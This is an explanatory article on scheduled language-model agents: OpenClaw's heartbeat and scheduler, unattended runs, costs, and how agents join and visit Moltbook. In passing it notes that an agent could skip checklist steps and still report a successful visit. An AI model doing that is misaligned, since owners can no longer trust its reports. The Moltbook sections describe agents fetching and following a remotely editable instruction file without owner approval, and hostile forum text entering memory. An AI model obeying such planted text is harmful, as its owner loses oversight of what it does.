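# Autonomous agent loops built on language models: scheduling, unattended browsing and posting, and safety limits

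## What is an autonomous agent loop, and where did it come from?

An autonomous agent loop is a program that starts a language model on a timer, connects it to tools such as a web browser or an email account, and lets it read and act while nobody is present. It might check an inbox every half hour, or read a forum and post replies overnight. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues it. Programmers had experimented with similar programs since 2023, but such loops became widespread only in early 2026, with OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, and Moltbook, a forum where such assistants post and people may only read. By late 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Google all offered commercial agents that keep working after their users have left.

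### The parts of an agent

The basic unit of an agent loop is the model call, in which a program sends the model a block of text and gets a block of text back. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to resend any earlier text that the next call should take into account. The most text a model can take in at one call is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

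A language model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs. To open a web page, for example, the model writes a fetch command with the page's address. Ordinary software called the harness then reads the line, fetches the page, adds its text to the transcript and runs the model again. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way. Because the model can act only through the harness, the harness can block any action the model requests.

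The session is the running transcript that the harness sends to the model. It grows over time, and sending it costs money each time. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a scheduled run uses roughly 100,000 tokens if it carries the full conversation history, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts with an empty session.

Long-term memory holds whatever needs to last beyond a session, in files or database entries that the agent writes and later sessions read. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, report that OpenClaw keeps a local store of past interactions and a file named SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's personality. A model that retains nothing between sessions can therefore appear to remember past events and keep the same personality from week to week. In *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction to the agents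 it runs, the Bau Lab explains that, unlike a chatbot, an agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running whether or not anyone is talking to it.

### Two loops, one inside the other

Suppose an agent's owner (the person who set it up and on whose behalf it acts) wants it to watch a gardening forum and answer questions about tomatoes. In one run, the model first outputs a tool call for the list of new posts, and the harness returns the list. The model then outputs a call to open a thread about yellowing leaves, followed by a call to post a reply, containing the reply's text. The harness posts the reply and reports success. The model then produces a closing remark with no tool call, and the run ends. This inner cycle is the tool loop, and every agent has one, even one that acts only when its owner types a request.

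The outer loop starts the runs. In OpenClaw the main timer is the heartbeat, which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes with a prompt to read a checklist file and decide whether anything needs attention. A scheduled run is everything from the moment a timer wakes the agent until the result is recorded. The tool loop ends when the model stops calling tools, but the outer loop keeps starting new runs until somebody switches it off.

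That difference matters a lot for safety. If the model misreads a thread during a single run that its owner started, the result is one bad reply. But if the cause is in the checklist or long-term memory, the mistake can recur up to 48 times a day on a half-hourly timer. The usual sales term, "always-on", is also a little misleading, because the model does nothing between runs and only a small, conventional scheduling program stays on.

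### What a heartbeat used to be

The term "heartbeat" is much older than language-model agents. In a cluster of servers, a heartbeat is a short signal, carrying no task, that one machine sends to the others every few seconds to show that it is still running. If several in a row fail to arrive, the other machines assume that the sender has failed, and one of them takes over its work.

OpenClaw's heartbeat works in nearly the opposite direction, as a message sent to the agent to set it to work. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), a documentation file from 26 December 2025, already defined it as a periodic turn that lets the model raise whatever needs attention without pestering the user. The mechanism therefore predates Moltbook by at least a month. It keeps a trace of the older meaning, since a run that turns up nothing ends with a fixed all-clear phrase. But OpenClaw drops that phrase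 by default, so in the owner's chat a working agent with nothing to report looks much like one that has crashed.

Other projects now use the term in the same sense. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, part of the manual for an agent named Hermes, gives the example of telling the agent to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. The Hermes heartbeat runs inside the existing conversation, with all its context, while a separate scheduling command starts a new session each time.

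### Approving, watching, absent

How much a person has to do with any of this varies, and the tomato reply is enough to show the range.

When an owner must approve each action, the harness shows them the draft and holds the posting call until they press a button. Owners do let wrong or rude answers through, particularly late in a long series of harmless requests, but nothing reaches the forum without their approval.

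An owner can watch the agent's browser on a screen and stop it, but a reply goes out unless the owner intervenes in time. Posting takes about a second, so the owner will often catch a bad reply only after it is public. Watching is therefore better at preventing a second mistake than the first. It works well for slow or reversible actions but poorly for fast, public ones.

A run is unattended when nobody is present to clarify an instruction, approve an action or interrupt. For example, a timer might start the agent at three in the morning, and the agent reads a thread and posts. The owner might find out later that morning, from an irritated moderator, or not at all.

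Products mix these arrangements. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the company said that the agent would ask permission before any action with consequences and that users could interrupt it or take over its browser, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. Users would thus approve some actions and watch the rest. A single task can mix arrangements too. An agent that reads the forum at night and keeps its draft until the owner wakes up needs human approval to post but not to read, so hostile text in a thread could enter its memory before the owner sees the draft. Asking who is present for a given action is therefore more useful than asking whether a whole product is "autonomous".

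### From ReAct to OpenClaw

The tool loop took roughly its present form in 2022, when Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. They prompted a model to alternate between a written thought, an action and the action's result. In their question-answering tests, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The model could then use text from the page in later steps, as well as what it had learned in training, but a person or a test set still supplied every question.

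The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, and it greatly reduced the number of prompts a user had to write. The user typed a goal, and the program had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, break it into steps, carry them out and propose more. By default it asked the user to authorise each command, but a "continuous" mode removed this check. Users soon found that it tended to repeat the same steps while the bill for model calls grew. AutoGPT showed that a model could run for a long time without a person, but not that it could get much done, and a person still had to start it.

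OpenClaw began as a weekend project. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded a document-software company, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to build a relay between WhatsApp and a language model. He published it on 24 November as Warelay, and by January it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic, whose model is named Claude, complained about the trademark, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Willison (2026) uses timestamps in the code history to date the next change, to OpenClaw, to 3:15 a.m. Central European Time on 30 January.

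Steinberger combined mostly existing features into a harness that runs on the owner's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, works with models from several companies, keeps a memory, and wakes itself up. It also reads skills, which are text files with instructions for using a service. Weidener and colleagues found more than 5,700 of these in the project's public registry when they collected their data around the start of February. By 2 March, about 247,000 accounts had starred the project on GitHub, which hosts its code. Stars measure attention, but they are weak evidence of how many people ran the program, and weaker evidence of how many left it running.

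Steinberger announced in mid-February that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. He wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that his next aim was an agent that "even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". In March the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks on security grounds.

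### Moltbook, and OpenClaw after it

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, in the middle of the renaming. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, modelled it on Reddit, with threads, votes and topic groups named submolts. He said his own agent had written all the code. Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, though security researchers traced these to about 17,000 owners. How many agents were really acting alone remains in dispute. Weidener and colleagues counted six academic papers on the two projects within fourteen days, all preprints or technical reports without peer review.

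It is uncertain how often agents visit the site. Schlicht told a reporter that they check it every 30 minutes or so. Weidener and colleagues report a scheduled visit about every four hours, but also cite an analysis that found no reliable four-hour pattern in the posts. The two figures may well describe different timers, since OpenClaw's default heartbeat is 30 minutes and an agent can wake many times without visiting any one site. Either way, a platform's documented schedule is weak evidence of when its agents act.

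Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved the forum's team into its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The forum stayed open, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them as verified by a human owner.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, the browser interface, memory, skills, automations and security. The program became much easier to install, but its sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, was not on by default. Reviewers at The Register criticised this combination. Their complaint seems fair, because the people an easier installer brings in are the least likely to find the setting. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in the autumn with more work on automations.

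### What the large companies sell

In product announcements, "keeps working in the background" can mean either a long tool loop that a person started and then left, or an outer loop that starts runs by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (July 2026) describes a long tool loop, in which ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours but works towards a goal that a user has set. The company's workspace agents, which teams build and share, also have an outer loop. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, they run in the cloud while the user is away, and users can schedule them or have them answer requests in Slack.

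Consumer versions launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that "proactively helps with people's goals", which implies that it starts some tasks without a message from the user. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse was at first available only in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Hobbyist projects influenced Muse, which SiliconANGLE described as an effort to compete with OpenClaw and its imitators.

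OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, persistent agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* groups them with Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which works around the clock across Google's services, even when the user's device is locked or switched off. By 10 November, Muse ran on smartwatches and one dot could operate several of its user's own computers, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). The same article names Grok Bot as another always-on assistant. In China, Tencent and Z.ai also announced services built on OpenClaw, and by May Microsoft was internally testing a desktop program based on it.

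Moving the harness into a company's cloud changes who can stop it. An OpenClaw agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps, though its owner can rent a server to keep it running, as the Bau Lab did. A dot or Muse keeps running when the user closes the laptop. Cloud hosting also lets the company place controls outside the agent's reach. Meta says a system named Sentinel monitors Muse's behaviour, and Shivam reports that Muse can return to the user when a task needs a decision or approval.

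The commercial agents also differ from Moltbook's in whom they talk to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* specify that a dot on the phone's messaging service can exchange texts only with its own user. The rule doesn't cover the thousands of applications a dot can connect to, some of which reach other people.

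## How does a scheduler wake an agent and run it unattended?

A scheduler is ordinary software that keeps a list of jobs, each with an instruction and its next due time, and starts a run at that time. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs in the Gateway, the long-running program that connects the model to the owner's messaging apps, and not in the model. No job can therefore start while the Gateway is off.

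For most of 2026 OpenClaw had both ordinary timed jobs and the heartbeat. By November the project had retired the heartbeat and converted existing heartbeats into ordinary jobs. The steps of a run stayed much the same, and Nous Research's Hermes follows similar steps.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the gardening agent's owner wants it to look for new tomato questions every half hour. Leaving out most of the error handling, the harness does roughly this:

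```
when a job falls due:
    if outside_active_hours or agent_busy or checklist_empty:
        record("skipped")
        set_next_run()
        stop

    transcript = instructions + checklist
    if job uses a shared session:
        transcript = earlier_conversation + transcript

    repeat until time_limit:
        reply = call_model(transcript)
        if reply has no tool call:
            leave the loop
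        result = run_tool(reply)
        transcript = transcript + reply + result

    if reply is not "NO_REPLY":
        send(reply, owner)
    record(outcome)
    set_next_run()
```

The checks at the top take almost no compute, because the harness makes them before it calls the model. Active hours are a daily window in the owner's time zone, meant to prevent messages at 3 a.m. *How OpenClaw Works #2*, an engineering blog post on the project's early code, explains that the heartbeat ran anyway if the hours were missing or unreadable. The reason given is that a message at a bad hour is better than a lost reminder. This is reasonable for reminders but less so for an agent that posts in public, since a typo in the settings would let it post all night.

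The harness also waits if the agent is in the middle of other work, such as answering its owner. OpenClaw skips the run if the checklist exists but is empty, but if there is no checklist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. An owner who wants fewer runs should therefore empty the checklist rather than delete it.

The harness then sends the model the job's instruction, as if the owner had just typed it, along with the checklist. In a shared session, it puts the earlier conversation before both.

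The agent then runs its tool loop under a time limit. By default, the July 2026 version of OpenClaw stops a heartbeat run after ten minutes, or after one heartbeat interval if that is shorter. Other agent jobs with their own sessions get 60 minutes. Hermes limits inactivity instead, and according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, it stops a job by default after ten minutes with no tool call and no output, so a busy run can last for hours. Unlike a fixed limit, an inactivity limit lets a long, useful job finish, but it won't stop an agent that keeps reloading the same broken page.

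### How a run reports nothing

Most checks find nothing, but a model call always returns some text, so the owner of the gardening agent could get 48 messages a day saying there were no tomato questions. To prevent this, the model replies with an all-clear phrase when it has nothing to report, and the harness drops it. OpenClaw originally used HEARTBEAT_OK and now uses NO_REPLY. Hermes accepts NO_REPLY or [SILENT].

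Models sometimes add other text to the all-clear phrase, so the harness needs a rule for those replies. OpenClaw's version of 7 January 2026 dropped a reply if the phrase came at the start or end and the remaining text was no more than 30 characters. By July the limit was 300 characters. The higher limit filters out more unnecessary text, but it can also hide a real warning. If the model wrote two sentences about a failed payment and then added the phrase, the owner would never see them. The documentation therefore tells users that an alert should not contain the phrase.

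*How OpenClaw Works #2* describes two further ways the early code limited repetition. After an all-clear, the harness cut the exchange out of the transcript so that dozens of empty checks a day would not crowd out real conversation. It also dropped any message identical to the last one it had sent, if that one had gone out within the past 24 hours. It kept that message only in working memory, so a restart could let one duplicate through.

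Finally, the harness records the result. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* distinguishes whether the run executed (ok, error or skipped) from whether the whole job was completed (succeeded, failed or unknown). A single "ok" would hide cases where an agent wrote a good summary that never reached its owner. The history also shows when an agent stayed silent on purpose, so an owner can check whether a quiet agent has crashed, though OpenClaw keeps finished runs for only seven days.

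### The unattended run contract

Language models trained for conversation often end a reply with a plan or a question, such as an offer to draft an answer if the user would like one. This is fine when someone is there to respond, but an unattended run then ends without the task being done.

OpenClaw handles this with an "unattended run contract", a set of instructions for runs in their own session and runs triggered by an outside program. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* explains that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, so the agent's final reply has to be the finished work, not a plan, an acknowledgement or a request for input. If nothing needs doing, the agent returns NO_REPLY. If something went wrong, it reports the failure plainly and leaves any retry to the scheduler. The November index of the documentation, OpenClaw's *Automations*, still lists the contract.

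The owner can make exceptions. A scheduled job's instructions take priority if they deliberately ask for a question or a plan, and the agent may also delete a job that is no longer needed. Neither exception applies to a run triggered from outside, such as by an incoming email, because someone other than the owner may have written the text that started it.

The contract relies mainly on instructions, which a model can fail to follow, so OpenClaw backs up some of it in code. If the first result is only an interim message such as "on it", the harness prompts the model once more for the actual result. If the harness blocked a command, it does not record the run as a success just because the model's final message is positive.

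The contract has a drawback for agents that deal with people. If the gardening agent can't tell whether a thread wants advice or sympathy, it can't ask the owner under the contract, so it has to guess, report a failure or stay silent. An owner who prefers to be asked can write that into the job, for example by telling the agent to send a draft whenever it is unsure. The contract covers only what the agent returns at the end, while permissions determine which tools it may use along the way.

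### Missed, overlapping and failed runs

A laptop that sleeps for four hours misses eight half-hourly checks. When it wakes, OpenClaw and Hermes both merge the missed checks into one, so the agent doesn't read the same forum eight times in a row. After a full restart, OpenClaw briefly delays overdue agent jobs so that it can finish starting up before calling any models. The owner can also set OpenClaw to skip missed recurring jobs.

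Hermes treats a run as merely late if the delay is less than half the job's interval, with the allowance limited to between two minutes and two hours. The allowance is 30 minutes for an hourly job and two hours for a daily one. After a longer delay, Hermes makes a single catch-up run, or none if the owner has turned catching up off, and logs the reason for any skip. Merging missed runs into one suits checks, where only the current state matters. It suits a job such as writing a diary entry for each day much less, because the other missed runs are never made up.

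The opposite problem is overlapping runs. If a check takes 40 minutes on a 30-minute timer, a second run could start before the first ends, and both could reply to the same unanswered thread. Hermes prevents this with a lock on the scheduler and a claim on each running job. The run renews its claim every minute, and the claim lapses after five minutes without renewal, so a crashed run can't block its job forever. The May 2026 sample configuration in OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* allowed only one scheduled run at a time.

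Runs usually fail for temporary reasons, such as an overloaded model provider or a dropped connection. OpenClaw retries a recurring job after 30 seconds, then after 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes, and resets the delay to 30 seconds after a success. If each attempt fails immediately, this gives four retries in the first hour, whereas a constant 30-second delay would send about 120 to a service that is already failing. After repeated errors, the scheduler disables the job and notifies the owner.

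Retrying is only safe if the failed attempt did nothing that matters. If a run posts its reply to the forum and crashes before recording it, a retry could post it again. OpenClaw and Hermes both risk losing a message to avoid sending it twice. OpenClaw partly guards against duplicates by recording that it is about to deliver a result before it does so. If the program then crashes, it marks the delivery of a one-off job as "unknown" and leaves the job switched off until the owner has checked. It also doesn't rerun a job merely because the message failed to arrive. Hermes moves a job's next due time forward before starting the run, so a job that crashes the program won't crash it again at every restart.

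But the guard covers only messages sent through the harness. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it does not make other tool actions happen "exactly once". If the gardening agent posts through a browser and the program stops before the final report, a one-off job can run and post again. A simple remedy is for the job to check the thread for its own reply before writing one.

### Timers, clocks, events and the agent's own choice

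The simplest way to start runs is at a fixed interval, such as every 30 minutes. This suits checks where the exact minute doesn't matter, but most of them will find nothing new.

A clock schedule instead runs the agent at set times, such as seven o'clock every weekday. Developers usually write these schedules in the notation of cron, a Unix scheduling program, which is easy to get wrong. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of an owner who wants a job to run at 9 a.m. on the 15th, but only if that is a Monday. The obvious expression runs the job on the 15th and also on every Monday, which is five or six times a month instead of at most once. Many people schedule jobs on the hour, so OpenClaw spreads these jobs over up to five minutes to avoid a spike in load.

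An event trigger starts a run when something happens, such as an email arriving, a command finishing or a new line appearing in a log. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved tasks for its coding agent that can start on a schedule, on a request from another program, or on a GitHub event. Event triggers react quickly and start no runs when nothing happens, but they let outsiders control when the agent runs, so a hundred emails can cause a hundred runs. OpenClaw therefore combines log lines that arrive during a run into one batch, and its October heartbeat left at least 30 seconds between event-driven runs. This spacing slows a burst of runs but doesn't cap what the agent does or spends in a day.

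The agent can also propose its own next check. In OpenClaw, the owner sets a shortest and a longest interval, such as 15 minutes and 4 hours, and during a run the agent can ask to be woken again in, for example, 30 minutes. The harness silently adjusts any request outside these bounds and ignores the request if the run fails. This would suit a forum, where active threads need checking again sooner than inactive ones. Without a lower bound, a post could lead the agent to check constantly, because the agent bases its request partly on text that strangers wrote.

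Agents can help create jobs as well as pace them. When an owner has asked for much the same thing several times, OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule it, restates the task and time in a plain sentence, and waits for approval. It then runs the job once immediately so the owner can see real output, and deletes the job if the test fails. The job is active from the start because the scheduler raises alerts only about active jobs, so one left waiting for a second approval could be forgotten. Hermes is stricter about scheduled runs and removes the scheduling tool from them, so a job can't create further jobs.

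### Shared and isolated sessions

What the agent knows when it wakes depends on the session the job uses. OpenClaw's September documentation offers four arrangements.

| Session | What the model sees | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Main | The agent's ongoing conversation with its owner | Reminders |
| Current | The recent part of the conversation in which the owner created the job | Recurring work that needs some background |
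| Custom | A separate transcript that grows from run to run | Daily reports that build on earlier ones |
| Isolated | A new transcript each time | Self-contained chores |

In a shared session, if the owner mentions at lunch that the tomatoes have blight, the afternoon check can take it into account. An isolated run doesn't have access to that conversation, so its instruction has to include everything it needs, including addresses, names and the desired format, because nobody is there to supply missing details. While the heartbeat still existed, OpenClaw recommended it for jobs that benefited from the full conversation and needed only approximate timing, and a separate job when the timing had to be exact or the run isolated.

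In a shared session, a heartbeat can also affect the owner's conversation, since whatever the agent reads during a check can stay in the conversation and influence later replies. Settings can carry over too. If a heartbeat switched the session to a smaller, cheaper model, that model could still be in place when the owner next wrote, and could fail because the conversation was too long for it.

Scheduled jobs in Hermes are also only partly isolated. Each job starts with no conversation history but still loads the agent's long-term memory files, so every run loads any mistaken note in those files.

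The Hermes heartbeat runs inside an existing conversation. Nous Research allows one heartbeat per session, with a minimum interval of 60 seconds. It fires only when the session is idle and no message from the owner is waiting. If several intervals pass while the agent is busy or switched off, the agent runs only one check afterward. The prompt tells the agent to answer briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed, which discourages it from inventing work.

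Resetting the conversation clears its heartbeat, which is a useful safety property because the instruction disappears along with the context that gave it meaning. In early OpenClaw, a heartbeat belonged to the agent as a whole and kept running however often the subject changed.

### When a script is enough

Many checks need no language model. A few lines of code can check whether a web page has changed, count the jobs in a queue or check whether a disk is full, and they give the same result every time for the same input. OpenClaw can run such a script on a schedule without calling a model and send its output to the owner.

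Combining a script with a model is often better. OpenClaw lets an owner attach a small condition script to an agent job. The script runs first, compares its results with those saved last time, and starts the model only if the change meets the condition. It can run as often as every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and each check is limited to 30 seconds and five tool calls. For the gardening forum, the script would look for posts newer than the last one it recorded, and the model would judge whether any of them was really about tomatoes.

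Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* presents a similar pattern, except that the agent runs even when the script finds no change. In its example, a script checks a pricing page every hour and reports whether it has changed. If it hasn't, the agent only returns [SILENT]. The script makes each run smaller and more reliable, but the owner still pays for 24 model calls a day.

The two also handle failed runs differently. The Hermes example saves the page's new state before the agent looks at it. If the agent's run then fails, the next check compares the page with that saved state and finds no change, so the owner never hears about the new price. OpenClaw saves a condition script's state only after the run it triggered succeeds, so a later check can still catch the change.

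Scripts can also fail quietly. After a site redesign, a script can keep searching for an element that no longer exists, and the owner sees the same result as when there is nothing to report. OpenClaw's run history is little help because it doesn't record quiet condition checks. The documentation advises writing watchers that report their own failures as well as the event they are watching for.

### What a day of checks costs

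Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and, at a higher rate, for those it writes. Nearly all the cost of an idle check comes from reading, so the daily bill is roughly the number of runs per day, times the tokens read per run, times the price per token read.

Notebookcheck reported that one user's OpenClaw agent sent about 120,000 tokens of context to Anthropic's Claude Opus at each half-hourly check, at about $0.75 a time. It made about 25 checks overnight, mostly to find out whether it was daytime yet, at a total cost of $18.75. That works out at $6.25 per million tokens. The table applies this rate to OpenClaw's own estimates of 100,000 tokens for a run with the full conversation and up to 5,000 for an isolated one. The last two rows assume that a script does the checking and finds something for the model to handle three times a day.

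| Arrangement | Model runs per day | Tokens read per day | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared session, every 30 minutes | 48 | 4,800,000 | $30.00 | $900 |
| Isolated session, every 30 minutes | 48 | 240,000 | $1.50 | $45 |
| Script first, then shared session | 3 | 300,000 | $1.88 | $56 |
| Script first, then isolated session | 3 | 15,000 | $0.09 | $3 |

The dollar figures are proportional to the token price, so a model at $1 per million tokens would bring the first row down to $4.80 a day, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same. In this example, starting each run in a fresh session saves 95 percent, while doubling the interval to an hour saves only half. Using both a script check and fresh sessions cuts the cost to 1/320 of the original.

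Real bills will differ. A run that uses tools costs more because it calls the model several times and sends the growing transcript each time, though many providers discount text they have processed recently. The user in Notebookcheck's example could also have avoided nearly all of the expense by using a clock schedule to run the agent once in the morning, when the reminder was due.

### How OpenClaw retired the heartbeat

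OpenClaw's documentation over the year shows the project moving one function after another out of the heartbeat and into the scheduler.

In January 2026 the heartbeat was a single broad prompt that told the agent to read the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and "checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. The agent did this in its main session and sent any result to the chat app its owner had used last. A vague instruction added to a long conversation can lead a model to return to old tasks, and by July the default prompt told the agent to follow the file strictly and not to repeat tasks from earlier chats.

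The July version also let owners list several tasks in HEARTBEAT.md, each with its own interval, which in effect made the file a second scheduler. The project removed this feature in version 2026.8.1, and an upgrade tool called Doctor turned each listed task into a separate job.

By October, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the heartbeat was a job in the scheduler, though the system still managed it. Its checklist had moved from the file to a "scratch", a private text stored with the job, which the agent could rewrite for future runs. The January rule had sent the heartbeat's results to the last conversation, which could show a summary of someone's inbox to their friends. In July the heartbeat by default sent its results nowhere. By October it sent them by default to the owner's direct messages and never to a group.

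*Heartbeat migration*, from OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, describes the last step. Doctor converts each remaining heartbeat into an ordinary job that the owner can edit, disable or delete. Each job has its own schedule, prompt, model, session and history. Jobs that were switched off stay off. The upgrade also changes the database format so that older versions of the program can't run the converted jobs without applying their new restrictions.

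The conversion removed two protections. The harness no longer drops repeated messages, so an agent that notices the same overdue bill every half hour can report it each time. OpenClaw also used to skip a run before calling the model if there was no way to reach the owner, but now the run goes ahead and fails at delivery. Doctor prints a notice about both changes, but an owner who misses it may find out from repeated messages or from charges for model calls.

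A new OpenClaw installation still includes something very like the old heartbeat. Setup creates one active job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the owner's direct messages. Because it runs in the main conversation, it is the expensive kind of check and falls outside the unattended run contract as worded in the September documentation. If the owner deletes the job, it does not come back after a restart.

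## How does an agent browse and post on a platform by itself?

An agent can act on a platform through an API or through the pages that people use. An API (application programming interface) is a set of web addresses where programs send commands and get back structured data. Moltbook gives agents an API and text files that explain how to use it. An owner can enrol an agent with one message, and the agent then returns to the site on its own timer.

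### Joining Moltbook

The owner starts by sending the agent a link. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, shows the message Moltbook's home page suggested at the end of January, which told the agent to read and follow the site's skill file. The file begins with commands that download Moltbook's other instruction files to the owner's computer. The rest is mostly a list of API calls for reading, posting, commenting and creating submolts.

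The agent registers by sending Moltbook a name and a short description, with no password or existing account. According to ClawHub's *moltbook*, a later copy of the skill in OpenClaw's public registry, Moltbook replies with an API key, a claim link and a short verification code. The agent attaches the key, a secret string, to its later requests, and anyone who obtains it can post as that agent. The skill still recommends saving the key in an ordinary text file, while ClawHub's security review of the skill advises using the operating system's protected store.

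The agent then passes the claim link to its owner, who posts the code publicly on X to show that a real account holder is responsible for the agent. In version 1.7.0 of the skill, preserved in Playbooks' *moltbook skill*, that post was the only step. Later versions also require the owner to confirm an email address, which gives them a login for replacing a lost or stolen key. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), Moltbook listed only 7.3 percent of registered agents as verified and linked to a person on 1 October.

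If the owner hasn't finished the setup, a scheduled agent can be able to read a platform but not post on it. In *Moltbook API Heartbeat and Account Status Check*, a log of one agent's visit, the agent could read the public feed, but Moltbook blocked every vote, comment and post until the owner had set up a dashboard account. Only the owner could complete that step, so more visits would not have helped.

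Finally, the skill includes an instruction for the agent to add Moltbook to its own recurring task list, which OpenClaw kept in the file HEARTBEAT.md in early 2026. Under the new entry, the agent should check how long ago it last checked Moltbook. If enough time has passed, it should fetch a file named heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server, follow the instructions in it, and save the current time. A single message from the owner can therefore lead to repeated visits. To find out whether the agent will return, the owner has to look in the task list, since the original conversation may not mention it.

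The agent saves the time of its last visit so that it doesn't check the forum too often. OpenClaw's timer might wake the agent every 30 minutes for other reasons, so under Moltbook's original four-hour rule the agent should skip the forum on seven of every eight wake-ups. But the model itself has to compare the saved time with the current time, and the harness doesn't block early visits. If the model doesn't save the time, the next check will look overdue. The agent can also visit too rarely when the timer and the rule are both set to 30 minutes. If a visit takes two minutes and the agent saves the time at the end, only 28 minutes will have passed at the next wake-up, and a model that applies the rule literally will visit only once an hour.

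### Four hours or thirty minutes?

Sources disagree about how often Moltbook asks agents to return, mainly because Moltbook changed its recommendation about a week after opening. Willison's copy of the skill, dated 30 January 2026, has agents check every four hours or more, as does version 1.7.0. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and put the change to a 30-minute interval on 5 February. The change could have happened slightly earlier, because a snapshot shows only that an edit had been made by then. The recommendation was still 30 minutes when Exame checked it in October.

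Some sources kept the old four-hour figure after the change. The security company Tenable used it in *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, published on 9 February 2026, and ClawHub has continued to distribute a copy of the skill with the four-hour rule. Reports from January that give 30 minutes may instead describe OpenClaw's own default heartbeat.

The later skill schedules a visit every 30 minutes, or up to 48 a day, but a few lines down it still describes the routine as "checking in a few times a day", so Moltbook seems to have made the edit in a hurry.

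The new interval also did not reach every agent automatically, because agents that joined in January had copied the four-hour rule into their own task lists. Updating the skill on Moltbook's server does not by itself change those copies.

### One visit, step by step

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and published the checklist that every agent followed. The researchers wrote this checklist to replace Moltbook's remote file and stored it with the agents. Every 20 minutes, a scheduler prompted each agent with one sentence to check its Moltbook heartbeat, and the agent then worked through seven steps.

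| Step | What the model decides | What the software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the home summary and answer comments on its own posts | Which comments to answer, and how | Moltbook chooses and groups the notifications |
| 2. Read the feed | Which three posts to pick | Moltbook returns the 25 newest posts, as the request specifies |
| 3. Comment on those posts | What to write, and the answer to a puzzle | Moltbook can hide the comment until it receives the right answer |
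| 4. Upvote | Which posts and comments are interesting | Moltbook records each vote |
| 5. Follow other agents | Whether it has upvoted an author several times | Moltbook names the author and reports whether the agent already follows them |
| 6. Write a post, if it has something to say | Whether to post, and the title, text and submolt | Moltbook limits the length and can set another puzzle |
| 7. Save the time of the visit | Whether to carry out the step, and what to write | The harness writes the file |

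The checklist also includes instructions that no software enforces. The agent is supposed to do every step in order and pick three posts, but neither the harness nor Moltbook checks this. The model could comment on one post, skip the voting and still report a successful visit. Several steps depend on phrases such as "genuinely find interesting", which no program could test. Software could easily count the past votes needed for the rule about following authors, but here the model has to work out the number from its transcript or notes.

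The puzzle in step 3 is a reverse captcha, meant to admit language models and block simpler spam programs. Moltbook scrambles a short arithmetic problem with odd capitals, stray symbols and broken words. In the skill's example, a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five, so the answer is 15.00. The agent has five minutes to reply, and Moltbook suspends an account if its last ten attempts have all failed. Nobody else sees the comment until the agent answers correctly. Wilson and colleagues warn that their session logs can therefore overstate how much their agents published.

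Moltbook also influences the visit through the home summary. In ClawHub's copy of the skill, the summary includes a prioritized list called "what_to_do_next" and ready-made API calls for replying to comments. The agents in the experiment never had to fetch Moltbook's remote checklist, but they still started each visit with a summary that could contain Moltbook's suggestions.

Tenable reports that an agent can comment in public without asking, but an owner has to approve a private conversation before it can begin.

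Wilson and colleagues restarted some sessions by hand during the week, after the server ran short of resources or Moltbook's rate limits interrupted a visit. They report about 400 visits per agent, compared with the 504 that a 20-minute timer allows in seven days.

### Why the remote file matters

An ordinary Moltbook agent fetches its checklist again at each visit. If Moltbook edits the file at noon, most agents on a 30-minute schedule will be following the new version by 12:30. Their owners don't have to install or approve anything and may never learn that the text has changed.

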